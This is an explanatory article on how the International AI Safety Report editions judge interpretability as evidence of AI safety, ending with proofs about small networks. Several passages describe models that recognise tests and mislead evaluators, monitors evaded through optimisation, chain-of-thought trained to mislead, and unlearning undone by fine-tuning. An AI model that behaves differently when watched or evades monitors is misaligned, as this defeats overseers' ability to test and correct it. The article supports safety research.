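# Interpretability and safety assurance in the International AI Safety Report

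## The report series, the inside of a model and what safety assurance requires

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific assessments of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the series, with advice from a panel nominated by some 30 countries and international bodies. The reports cover what this kind of AI can do, what risks it carries and how developers and governments can manage those risks. Their coverage of risk management includes interpretability, which is the study of how a model works internally and of methods for making this understandable to people. Anyone who has a model's file can look at every number in it, but whether this can show that the model is safe depends on what the file contains and how much certainty a claim of safety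 requires.

### Origin and procedure

The series began at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the British government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, thirty nations agreed there to build a shared evidence base through an international, independent report, and the UK commissioned Bengio to deliver it. On the same page, the UK commits to providing the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term home for it. The secretariat is in the UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute.

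An interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out six months later with contributions from 75 experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 contributing experts, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), had more than 100. Two shorter Key Updates came out between the two full editions because the field was moving too quickly for a single annual report, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

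| Publication | Date | Experts | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | Seoul, May 2024 |
| First full edition | 29 January 2025 | 96 | Paris, February 2025 |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | | |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | | |
| Second full edition | 3 February 2026 | over 100 | India, February 2026 |

The February 2026 edition is the latest. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a paper from November, still cites that one.

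A team of more than 30 people writes the text. Outside specialists read early drafts. Senior researchers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and an advisory panel of government nominees then comment on a combined draft. The company reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose models the Report assesses. They can object to the text but cannot veto it, because the writers have full discretion over the content. The panel gives technical feedback only. Its membership has changed a little over time. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on the Chair's website, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) count 29 nominating nations plus the UN, the OECD and the EU. The two earlier panels had 30 nations, including the United States, which is not on the 2026 list.

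The Report synthesises existing research and recommends no specific policies. According to its disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any one contributor or any government. Its statements are therefore a collective reading of the literature, and are a different kind of evidence from what Bengio or another contributor wrote elsewhere. Each edition also covers evidence only up to a certain date. Writing for the January 2025 edition closed on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were strong enough for Bengio to add a note at the front telling readers to bear them in mind. The February 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025.

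### From text to activations

A language model takes text and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, often thousands long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers.

Most leading models are transformers, in which each layer has two steps. The first, called attention, moves information between positions, so that the list for "it" can take in information from the noun that "it" refers to. The second transforms the list at each position separately, using many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token.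 The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The list of numbers that a layer produces while the model processes a given input is an activation. Written compactly, with $h_0$ for the numbers that stand for the input text, layer $l$ computes

$$h_l = f_l(h_{l-1}; W_l)$$

where $h_l$ is the activation and $W_l$ stands for the layer's parameters, mostly the weights. The parameters stay the same from one prompt to the next. The activations are different for every prompt, and they are where a model's handling of one particular request takes place. As the lists move up through the layers they tend to encode more abstract things. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an image model whose first layers detect edges and whose deeper layers combine the edges into faces.

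### Why nobody can read a model's behaviour off its parameters

Developers choose the form of $f$, the training data and the goal of training, but not the values of $W$. In an example from Bengio's May 2024 edition, a model is given the first 500 words of a Wikipedia article and trained to predict the 501st. Its first predictions are random. After each batch of errors, an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the errors smaller, and it repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting model can have trillions of parameters. The report describes most of its inner workings as "inscrutable", even to the developers, and notes that it comes without blueprints. It compares scientists' understanding of these systems to their understanding of brains or cells rather than aeroplanes or power plants.

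Anyone can download an open-weight model, print out its parameters and reproduce its arithmetic exactly, but there is no translation of those numbers into terms people can understand. Suppose a bank runs an assistant that must never tell one customer another customer's balance. In conventional software, a programmer could find the lines that check who is asking. A language model has no such lines. A weight of 0.37 means nothing by itself, since its effect depends on the numbers that reach it, and those depend on all the weights in the layers below. The same neuron also often responds to several unrelated things. The bank can run the model to see what it does with one prompt, but this only tests the model's behavior and doesn't explain the computation behind it.

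Secrecy limits who can study the inside of a model. Many researchers have only black-box access, which lets them send inputs and study the answers. Nearly all interpretability work requires white-box access, which covers a model's parameters and activations. Anyone with the parameters and the necessary hardware can compute the activations. The May 2024 edition also uses the term "outside-the-box" access for information about how a company built the system, including its data, documentation and engineering decisions. By then, companies were increasingly keeping their best models private. One proposed compromise would let independent auditors work with the full model in a secured environment, where they could study the weights but not leak them.

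### Mechanisms and representations

Interpretability research comes in two broad kinds, which support different claims about safety. Mechanistic interpretability aims to work out the step-by-step computation by which a model's parts produce its output. For example, suppose a small model is given "Mrs Okafor opened the letter. Then Mrs" and predicts "Okafor". In a mechanistic account, an attention step in an early layer might copy to each position some information about the token just before it, so that the information at "Okafor" now includes "preceded by Mrs". In a later layer, an attention step at the final "Mrs" finds the position with that information and copies the name "Okafor" to the output. If this account is right, the copying should stop when a researcher disables the early step, and it should still work with a surname that was not in the model's training data. The account therefore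 covers inputs that nobody has tried, which makes this kind of explanation attractive for safety.

Representation-level interpretability asks which concepts a model's internal states encode, without explaining the whole computation. A researcher could run 1,000 French and 1,000 English sentences through a model, record the activations at one layer and average each group. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction

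$$d = \bar{a}_{\text{French}} - \bar{a}_{\text{English}}$$

For a new sentence with activation $a$, the product $a \cdot d$ will tend to be high if the sentence is French. The researcher can therefore use $d$ to detect French without knowing how the model arrived at the encoding or whether later layers use it. To test whether they do, the researcher can add $d$ to the activations while the model processes an English prompt and see whether it answers in French.

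The second approach requires far fewer resources on a large model. It includes probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, and most work with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large dictionary of recognisable concepts. The distinction between the two approaches is not sharp, because a mechanism has to operate on some representation, and researchers often combine them.

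### How much assurance

Safety assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will stay within stated limits. Assurance claims fall into ordered levels, and a good deal of confusion about interpretability comes from using evidence for a claim at one level to argue for a claim at another.

The most basic step is finding a fault. A single transcript in which the bank's assistant reveals a stranger's balance proves there is one. Failing to find a fault is much weaker evidence that none exists. Developers employ red teams, people who attack a system to expose its weaknesses, yet according to the May 2024 edition, developers seem to have missed the prompts that defeat chatbots' safety rules in their own testing. Researchers began to study these prompts after ordinary users had found them.

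One rung up is estimating a failure rate. Suppose the bank runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failure at all. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003$$

So the bank can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, which is roughly three divided by the number of tests. That is good enough for many purposes, but less reassuring for a popular chatbot. According to the February 2026 edition, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If 700 million people each made one request a week, a failure rate of 0.03% would mean 210,000 failures a week. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

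The bigger difficulty is that the number holds only for inputs like those tested, drawn independently of one another. Ten thousand rewordings of the same question count as far fewer than 10,000 independent tests. Attackers also search for a prompt that works instead of sampling at random, and once one of them posts it online, the failure rate among people who copy it may be close to 100%. If the developer then adjusts the model, the old figure applies only to the previous version.

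A model may also behave differently because it is being tested, a problem most engineers never face. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update*, an Australian government summary of the October 2025 Key Update, lists research in which AI systems may detect an evaluation and mislead the evaluators. By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, and warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Regulators can rely largely on failure rates to approve drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because a drug does not work differently when it is in a trial. If a model can tell that it is being tested, more tests of the same kind don't help, because they all measure how it behaves under test and not how it behaves in real use.

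The strongest form of assurance is a safety guarantee, which is a proof that a system will not do a given thing, or a proven bound on the probability that it will. Testing every possible input is infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prompt of just 20 tokens can take about $10^{94}$ forms. In the May 2024 edition, the writing group stated flatly that computer scientists could not give guarantees of the form "System X will not do Y" for general-purpose AI. Bengio made a similar statement in July 2026 as co-chair of a separate UN scientific panel. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

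Most industries do without guarantees in this strict sense. In aviation, medical devices and defence software, the developer has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case can draw on test results, design analysis and monitoring plans. It can also rely on defence in depth, the layering of several imperfect safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. The gain from layering depends on how independently the safeguards fail. Three filters that each miss one attack in a hundred would together miss one in a million if their failures were unrelated, but one in a hundred if the same attacks got past all three.

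### What interpretability was supposed to add

Nuclear regulation illustrates the gap. The May 2024 edition cites a rule that requires operators to keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. Because engineers have the blueprints and know how each part of a plant can break, they can calculate how combinations of failures would lead to a release, without running reactors until they fail. Researchers hoped interpretability would provide some of this kind of knowledge about language models after they were built.

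Even a rough explanation might help find faults. If researchers saw that the bank's assistant refuses mainly because some component responds to the word "balance", a tester would try "how much money does she have?" instead. By 2024, interpretations had sometimes helped researchers find vulnerabilities.

Interpretability could help check an assumption behind measured failure rates that testing alone cannot, which is that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If a model encodes "this is a test" somewhere in its activations, a researcher who located that encoding could see whether it was active during the 10,000 clean runs, or suppress it and run them again. Good behaviour with the encoding suppressed would be better evidence about real use than any number of further tests. After release, a detector could also monitor the activations for signs of trouble, as one layer of protection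 among several.

The most ambitious hope is to rule a behaviour out. This depends on what the writing group calls counterfactual explanations, which support statements about what the model would have done with different inputs. The account of "Mrs Okafor" is a small example of this. A mathematician with a full and correct description of a model's computation could in principle reason about every input at once, as engineers do with a bridge design. Proof does not strictly require interpretability, since some researchers hope to get guarantees by checking the outputs of neural networks without examining their internal states. In May 2024 the writing group considered it unclear whether interpreting networks' inner structure would ever provide enough assurance.

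These uses also differ in how complete the explanation has to be. Finding a fault only requires understanding the faulty part, and a wrong guess wastes only a little of the tester's time. A proof, however, has to account for everything that could affect the output. Even if researchers can explain 99% of what a model computes, the behaviour they want to exclude may be in the remaining 1%. An explanation fitted to ordinary inputs is likely to miss a behaviour that rarely appears in the data.

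## What each edition concluded, from May 2024 to 2026

None of the three main editions concluded that studying a model's internals can show the model to be safe. Their reasons for doubt changed between May 2024 and February 2026, as did the amount of progress they acknowledged. The two Key Updates of late 2025 add less, mostly about why testing had become harder and what developers could monitor.

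### May 2024: a young field without guarantees

Bengio's interim report had three numbered sections on interpretability, more than either later edition. "Model transparency, explanations, and interpretations" was in the chapter on assessing AI systems, "Analysing and editing the inner workings of models" was under ways to train more trustworthy models, and "Explaining model actions" was under ways to monitor them. In a passage on technical factors that raise many risks at once, the report also treated poor understanding of how models work as a source of risk.

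The report judged the research to be nascent and said mechanistic interpretability could not yet compete with other ways of analysing models. Suppose a bank has two weeks before launch to find out whether its assistant leaks balances. One team writes hostile prompts and reads the answers, while another traces the components that handle customers' names. The second team's method is competitive if it finds leaks that the first team misses, or finds the same leaks with less work. This is a practical standard, so a method can fail it while producing true explanations, if they take too much work for what they reveal. A method that fails one year may also pass the next.

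The report also held that interpretations offer no formal guarantees and that more time and money alone would not provide them. An interpretation is a hypothesis about what a model's numbers do, and experiments on more inputs only make it more credible. A proof would require stating the hypothesis mathematically and bounding the effect of everything it leaves out.

The question of whether interpretability could at least make assessments more rigorous lay between these two judgements, and the report said that experts debated it. Bengio wrote in the foreword that there were "no doubt perspectives and evidence that this report has failed to capture", and the last pages before the glossary are headed "Differing views".

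### January 2025: some progress and a new reason for doubt

For the first full edition, Bengio and the writing group reorganised the text for policymakers and explicitly identified evidence gaps, or questions on which research was missing. Interpretability no longer had its own numbered sections. The report instead discussed it among the technical challenges for risk management and in the sections on risk assessment, training and monitoring.

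The International AI Safety Report concluded that interpretability techniques remained severely limited. It also said that researchers had become better at finding features, which are patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts a person can recognise, and had explained some of how models behave.

The new reason for doubt was that a model's information is spread across many neurons. A toy case shows why this causes trouble. Imagine a layer with only two neurons that has to encode three meanings of the word "balance": money in an account, a pair of scales and a gymnast's poise. The account meaning raises the first neuron by 1, the scales meaning raises the second by 1, and the gymnast meaning raises both by 0.7. If the three meanings are present with strengths $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, the activation is

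$$a = s_1(1,\,0) + s_2(0,\,1) + s_3(0.7,\,0.7)$$

Suppose a researcher records the activation $(0.7,\,0.7)$. The gymnast meaning at full strength would produce it, but so would the account and scales meanings together, at strength 0.7 each. With two measurements and three unknowns, there is no unique answer. The researcher can choose between them by assuming that only a few concepts are active at any one time. That assumption is often sensible, but it isn't derived from the model.

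Interventions have the same problem. Switching off the first neuron to stop the bank's assistant from handling balances also impairs its responses about gymnastics. In a real model, each concept may involve thousands of neurons and each neuron many concepts, so there is usually no single part to remove and inspect.

The spreading of information is a more serious objection than the youth of the field. A young field may mature with time, but the spreading is a property of the models themselves, and training produces it again in each new model. Interpretation is still possible, but researchers have to find the right units of analysis before they can explain anything with them, and an error at this first step carries over into every later one.

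The report noted a lack of evidence on whether interpretability would substantially inform how developers train and test their models. Laboratory work alone cannot supply that evidence. It would have to come from practice, such as a developer changing a training run because of something seen in the activations, or a safety test catching a fault that questioning the model had missed. More generally, the report acknowledged that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", including questions about how to reduce risk.

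### The two updates of late 2025

*International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, October 2025) focused on models' capabilities and the resulting risks. Its findings bear on interpretability because they weakened the main alternative, which is to question a model and judge its answers. One finding was that models may recognise a test and mislead evaluators, though the evidence came mostly from laboratory settings and Bengio and colleagues were unsure what it implied for real use.

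They also described a problem with judging a model by its answers. In some studies, models reached correct answers through flawed logic. In another, scores fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the benchmark questions. Models have become far more capable since, so these figures don't show what current models can do, but the problem has little to do with ability. A correct answer can come from many different computations, and some of those will give a wrong answer when the question changes. This matters more for the bank's assistant than for a mathematics test. Its 10,000 correct refusals could come from a rule about whose account it is, or from a tendency to refuse prompts that resemble the test prompts.

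The reasoning models covered in October also produced something new to read, a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps written out before the final answer. It is in ordinary language, so people can read it without a theory of activations. But the computation that produces each word still takes place in the activations, so the chain of thought is an output of the model and not a transcript of that computation.

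A month later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, dealt with safeguards. They listed five points at which a developer can monitor an AI system:

- the hardware it runs on
- the inputs it receives
- its internal computations
- its chain of thought
- its outputs

The aim of monitoring internal computations is to pick up "early signs of unsafe behaviour". An activation monitor can be useful for this without supporting any guarantee of safety. However, the International AI Safety Report warned that attackers had beaten systems with several layers of safeguards by designing an attack to break each layer in turn. Adding an internal monitor to those layers helps most if the attacker does not know about it or cannot practise against it.

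The November update also covers researchers' attempts to suppress harmful knowledge by altering how a model represents concepts internally, for example by removing "violence" or "abuse". According to Bengio and colleagues, people with the skill to fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on new examples, can often reverse such edits. They also report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo unlearning, a related family of methods in which developers train a model to lose a dangerous ability.

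Fewer than 100 examples are hardly enough to teach a subject from scratch, so the knowledge was presumably still in the parameters and the edit had only blocked the usual route to it. An edited model can therefore pass every test and still return to its old behaviour after a short training run. Developers can control who does that training if they keep the parameters private, but not if anyone can download them. The update points to a sturdier alternative that needs no interpretation, which is to filter harmful material out of the training data. By February 2026, the estimate was that such filtering can be ten times more effective at preventing harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training.

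The update is cautious about safety cases, the structured safety arguments that other industries use. Several leading developers referred to them in their risk frameworks, but adoption was limited and their suitability for general-purpose AI "remains contested". An OECD analysis of 20 organisations found that few disclosed their full methods or checked systematically whether their documented controls matched practice. Better evidence from inside a model would strengthen one premise of a safety case, but it would not show whether a company follows its documented controls.

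The November edition reached no conclusion on whether interpretability can be used to verify a model. It described a model's internals as something to monitor and edit.

### February 2026: "rarely competitive" and little used

The February 2026 edition covers interpretability only briefly. Its main treatment is four paragraphs and two table rows, in about 150 pages before the references. Interpretability does not appear in the opening list of seven notable developments since January 2025 or in the conclusion. The executive summary gives it half a sentence: "the inner workings of models remain poorly understood".

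The main conclusion appears among the technical and institutional challenges, under the heading "Model outputs cannot yet be reliably explained". Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. The section repeats the argument about distributed information and gives the scale of the models as another reason. It also criticizes existing techniques because they require "major simplifying assumptions" and "can be misleading if used incorrectly".

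The second criticism is milder than it may look, since it implies that correct use avoids the trouble, but that only helps an analyst who can tell correct use from incorrect use. The report does not explain what correct use consists of. Surgery may reveal that a doctor misread a scan, but there is often no independent account of a model's computation to compare with a reading of its activations, so a misreading may never be discovered.

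Some of the people with the best access to large models have also published evidence of the limits of their own methods. Of the twelve works that the edition cites for the two criticisms, five carry an asterisk, which marks references that an AI company published or that have a majority of authors from such companies.

The same passage also lists consequences beyond research. Without reliable explanations, it is harder to design oversight, set standards for safety testing and assign liability. If the bank's assistant discloses a balance, the cause might be the developer's training, the bank's instructions, a third company's tool or the wording of an attack. A trace of the computation might help a court determine which, but at present the parties would mostly argue from inputs and outputs.

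#### What the edition credits

The more hopeful material is in the section on technical safeguards, where Bengio and colleagues discuss research into stronger assurance. They say that studying a model's internal computations could help identify risks and make "more convincing arguments that the model is safe". The second aim is the closest the edition comes to treating interpretability as evidence in a safety case.

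The writers credit two pieces of work. In a proof of concept, researchers showed that tools for analysing a language model's internal computation could help evaluators identify harmful behaviours. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began to analyse model internals to study situational awareness and what the writers call "intent" (their quotation marks). Situational awareness means a model's ability to use information about itself or its circumstances, such as the fact that it is being tested. Both references carry the asterisk that marks industry work. In both cases people close to a developer had access to the model, built the tools and reported the result, though that is no reason to disbelieve the findings.

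The International AI Safety Report describes such methods as "currently not common or known to be competitive with other evaluation techniques". They may be better than anyone has shown. The evidence lacks a fair comparison in which two teams search for the same hidden fault in the same model on the same budget, one by looking inside the model and the other only by asking it questions. According to the evidence gaps at the end of the section, developers use adversarial training, in which a model learns to resist attacks, on almost every leading model, while interpretability and formal verification "have seen little use to date in production systems".

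The section on loss of control also lists interpretability as one of several ways to detect and prevent misalignment early in development. Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. The report describes interpretability techniques as a way to examine a model's internal components and "identify concerning behaviours", but does not estimate how well they work.

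The summary table of safeguards splits the subject across two rows. One row covers interpretability together with tools for safety verification. These "enable evaluators to make higher-confidence assurances of safety", but the current ones rely on assumptions and are "rarely competitive performance-wise in practice". The last phrase is ambiguous because the row includes methods for designing models as well as for checking them. It may mean that models built to be understandable do worse at ordinary tasks, or that the checking methods find less than other tests. Both could be true, and the two problems would need different remedies.

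The other row covers monitors of internal computation. These can be "an efficient way to detect deception", though current methods "lack robustness and reliability". A simple detector needs little extra computation because the model computes its activations anyway, but it may not work on a new topic or against somebody who is trying to fool it. Monitoring can also become unreliable if developers optimise a system using the monitor's scores, because the training then rewards anything that keeps the score low, including evading the monitor.

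The edition leaves unresolved a difficulty with detecting deception inside a model. It defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and notes that this makes no assumption about a model's inner experience. A developer who builds an internal detector needs examples labelled "deceptive" and "honest", and under this definition the labels have to come from behaviour. The detector may then learn the activations that go with known kinds of deception, but to make a safety argument, the developer would need to know whether it also detects kinds that nobody has yet caught.

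The same table has a row for chain-of-thought monitoring, which it describes as an effective way to understand and spot flaws in how models reason. It adds that the method can be unreliable, and that models trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead. The report therefore treats the readable text as more useful than the activations for understanding a model, at least for now, though the text could become less reliable if developers train on it.

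#### Higher confidence without a guarantee

According to the edition's safeguards table, interpretability and verification tools enable "higher-confidence assurances of safety", while according to its passage on explanation, computer scientists cannot provide "robust, quantifiable assurances" that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours. These claims are compatible if the first is a comparison and the second an absolute standard. An evaluator who has found nothing alarming in a model's activations may reasonably be more confident than one who has only read its answers, but still cannot say how much more confident or quantify the remaining risk.

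According to the section on reliability, even developers often cannot meaningfully explain a model's behaviour, anticipate specific failures or demonstrate that such failures will not occur. Each of these is harder than the one before. A developer might explain one leak by finding the component responsible and still fail to foresee the next, which happens by another route. Even a developer who could foresee ten kinds of leak would not have shown that no other kind exists. The work credited in February 2026 helps developers explain behaviour and, to some extent, anticipate failures.

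For demonstration the writers turn to mathematical proof, and they treat it as a different approach from interpretation. A proof of safety establishes a statement of the form

$$f(x)\ \text{is acceptable for every input } x \text{ in } S$$

where $f$ is the model and $S$ is the set of inputs that the proof covers. Somebody has to define both "acceptable" and $S$ precisely enough for mathematics. For an aircraft controller, $S$ might be a range of speeds and altitudes. For the bank's assistant it would have to include every way of asking about somebody else's money, in every language, with misspellings and in the middle of a poem.

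Bengio and colleagues name three limits of such proofs. The proofs assume that testing conditions match deployment conditions, and so that real inputs stay inside $S$. Researchers have not tested them against many types of adversary, and an adversary looks for inputs that the defenders left out. No one can currently scale them to large models. Bengio and colleagues report "significant debate among experts" over the promise of both lines of work, which stands out because the report's conclusion claims "a high degree of convergence" on core findings.

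A proof or an interpretation also needs a safety standard to be measured against. The edition's glossary defines the safety of an AI system as being unlikely to cause harm. Nuclear regulators define "unlikely" numerically, but AI companies' published safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. There was also no established way to validate a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable. Even if an interpretability team showed that a particular failure happens less than once in ten million conversations, it would often be unclear whether that was good enough and who should decide.

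#### Who can look inside

All of this requires white-box access. The February 2026 edition sets out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use to ones whose weights, data and code anyone may download without restriction. Only the last three levels give outsiders the weights. At the time of writing, the best of these open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks, and the edition predicts that they will help more researchers study highly capable systems. Developers can also give auditors full access to a model before releasing its weights.

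Even a lag of less than a year matters for assurance. Companies also have internal systems that are more capable than anything they offer the public. An independent team can therefore study last year's open model in complete detail but cannot access the models that most need checking. Methods may carry over from one model to the next, but findings about a particular set of parameters generally do not, and a safety argument needs findings about the model people will use.

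Limited access affects ordinary testing too. The report notes that red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have restricted access or few resources. Better access would improve this testing even if interpretability never produced a guarantee.

### The verdicts side by side

The table leaves out the October 2025 update, whose subject was capabilities and risks.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
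|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where interpretability appears** | Assessment, training, monitoring; also as a risk factor | Technical challenges, risk assessment, training, monitoring | Monitoring of deployed systems; edits to open models | Technical challenges, safeguards, loss of control |
| **Usefulness now** | Research nascent; mechanistic work not yet competitive | Techniques severely limited | Internal computations are one of five places to monitor | "Not common or known to be competitive"; little used in production |
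| **Guarantees** | None from interpretations | None claimed | None claimed; suitability of safety cases "contested" | No "robust, quantifiable assurances" yet |
| **Progress credited** | Some help in finding vulnerabilities | Finding features; explaining some behaviour | Ways to monitor and edit internals, though edits are often reversible | A proof of concept for finding harmful behaviour; Anthropic's study of internals |
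| **Stated uncertainty** | Value for rigorous assessment debated | Will it substantially inform training and testing? | Overall effectiveness of safeguards uncertain | "Significant debate among experts" |

### Changes of substance and changes of wording

The entries in the second row describe different things, so the change from young to severely limited to barely used doesn't show that the field declined. "Nascent" describes the field's age and "severely limited" describes what its techniques can do, and both can be true at once. The judgement about competitiveness is nearly the same in May 2024 and February 2026. Both editions also report a debate among experts, which the 2026 edition calls "significant".

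Some of the variation probably comes from changes in lead writers and purpose. Daniel Privitera was lead writer for the first two editions, while Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the updates and the February 2026 edition. The 2026 team also narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, which left less room for a survey of methods. However, Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper, Vasilios Mavroudis and Kwan Yee Ng belonged to the writing group of all three editions. Because the teams overlapped, their three similar verdicts are weaker confirmation than verdicts from three separate teams would be.

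The clearest substantive change between editions is in how interpretability is used. In January 2025, it was an open question whether interpretability would substantially inform testing. A year later, Bengio and colleagues cited a leading developer that had begun to examine its models' internals to study their awareness of being tested. This is some evidence that interpretability informs testing, but one company's practice does not settle the question, and the same edition reports little use in production systems. The passages on interpretability cite no comparable case of it changing how a developer trained a leading model.

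The need for such methods also grew, because by the end of 2025 models' ability to recognise tests had become a further reason to examine their internal workings. This makes a working internal check more valuable but doesn't improve any existing check, so any added urgency in the later texts is not a sign of greater confidence in the tools.

The explanation for the difficulty also became more specific. Since January 2025 the International AI Safety Report has attributed it partly to how models store information, and the 2026 edition adds that the techniques simplify heavily and can mislead. Researchers can test these claims. Finding reliable units of analysis in a large model, or a way to detect misleading explanations, would answer a stated objection. The objection that the field is nascent is hard to answer until the field matures.

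The report's position on guarantees barely changed, though the later wording is, if anything, less optimistic. The May 2024 edition said computer scientists could not promise that a system "will not do Y". The February 2026 edition said nobody could yet offer robust and quantifiable assurance, which is a lower standard because a well-founded estimate of a small failure rate would meet it. The difference may be unintentional, but taken literally, the 2026 wording means that nobody could provide either a proof or a trustworthy estimate of the failure rate.

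## Turning an understanding of a small network into a proof

We can prove what a tiny model will not do without interpretability, because a computer can run every possible input and check each answer. This brute-force method is infeasible for a language model, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of just ten words.

A feasible proof has to cover many inputs at once. For example, $2m + 2n = 2(m+n)$ shows that the sum of any two even numbers is even, without checking every pair. Researchers have tried to use the rules that neural networks follow in the same way. They chose networks small enough to check by brute force, so they could compare what they could prove with what is true.

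### How one small network adds

A classic test case is a network that does clock arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50 the answer is 37, since 150 is 37 more than 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs but eventually got nearly all the others right, so it had learned more than a list of answers.

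From the parameters and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network turns addition into rotation:

1. It converts each number into an angle. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $2\pi ka/113$, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. With $k = 14$, the number 100 goes round the circle 12 times and stops at 140°, while 50 stops at 70°.
2. It adds the angles, using the school identity $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$ and the matching one for sines. The total here is 210°.
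3. It compares the total with the angle of every possible answer $c$ by taking the cosine of the difference. The cosine is highest, at 1, when the two angles are equal. The number 37 is also at 210°, so it scores 1.
4. It does the same for four other frequencies (35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

The last step matters because one frequency leaves near-ties. At frequency 14 the number 45 is at 207° and scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer. The total score is

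$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

The trained network gives the five frequencies somewhat different weights. With equal weights, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4.

This formula has a very short proof of correctness. The score depends only on $a+b-c$, so there are only 112 wrong cases to check, whatever the two inputs are. Checking them shows that no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6, which proves the formula correct for all 12,769 pairs.

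However, this proof is only about the formula. To prove something about the network, we also need a limit on how far the two can differ. Nanda and colleagues had good experimental evidence that the network was close to the formula. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output made the network's error much larger, while deleting everything else cut the error by 70%. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores. But the researchers had not explained how the neurons produce products of sines and cosines, since a neuron only adds up its inputs and replaces negative totals with zero.

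Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how a related family of networks adds modulo 59. Each neuron in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve. The exact area is the cosine that the network needs. Using this explanation, they proved a limit on the error for all inputs at once, without running the network on any of them. The proven limit was between 48% and 70% of the quantity being computed, depending on the frequency, whereas the real error was 3% to 5%. They attributed the gap to their incomplete understanding of how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel out.

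### Proofs about picking the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the method of turning explanations into proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, identical except for their random starting values, to pick the largest number from a list of four, each between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million such lists, few enough to test them all, and the networks got 99.92% right on average.

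Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one less than it, almost regardless of the order of the list. The network then copies the number with the most weight. If a list contains 50, 49 and two much smaller numbers, 50 gets about 77% of the weight and 49 gets nearly all the rest.

Each proof consisted of a program that computes a number from a network's parameters and a mathematical argument that this number can never be higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the parameters are. A wrong explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but not make it false. Gross and colleagues devised 102 strategies for such proofs, ran them on all 151 networks and checked the approach on another 604 networks that handled lists of other lengths.

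| Type of proof | Operations needed | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder limit on one leftover error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof uses only part of the explanation. Because the output depends on a weighted average, the network is guaranteed to give the correct answer for the list 12, 33, 50, 7 if it does so for simpler lists such as 12, 12, 50, 7 and 33, 33, 50, 7. The program therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers. The proof is called cubic because the number of combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It is about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage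 points lower.

The gap between proven and actual accuracy matters for safety. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows errors on about 790,000 lists, although the networks actually make about 13,000. If an error on one of the unproven lists stood for a leaked bank balance, the proof would not rule out the leak.

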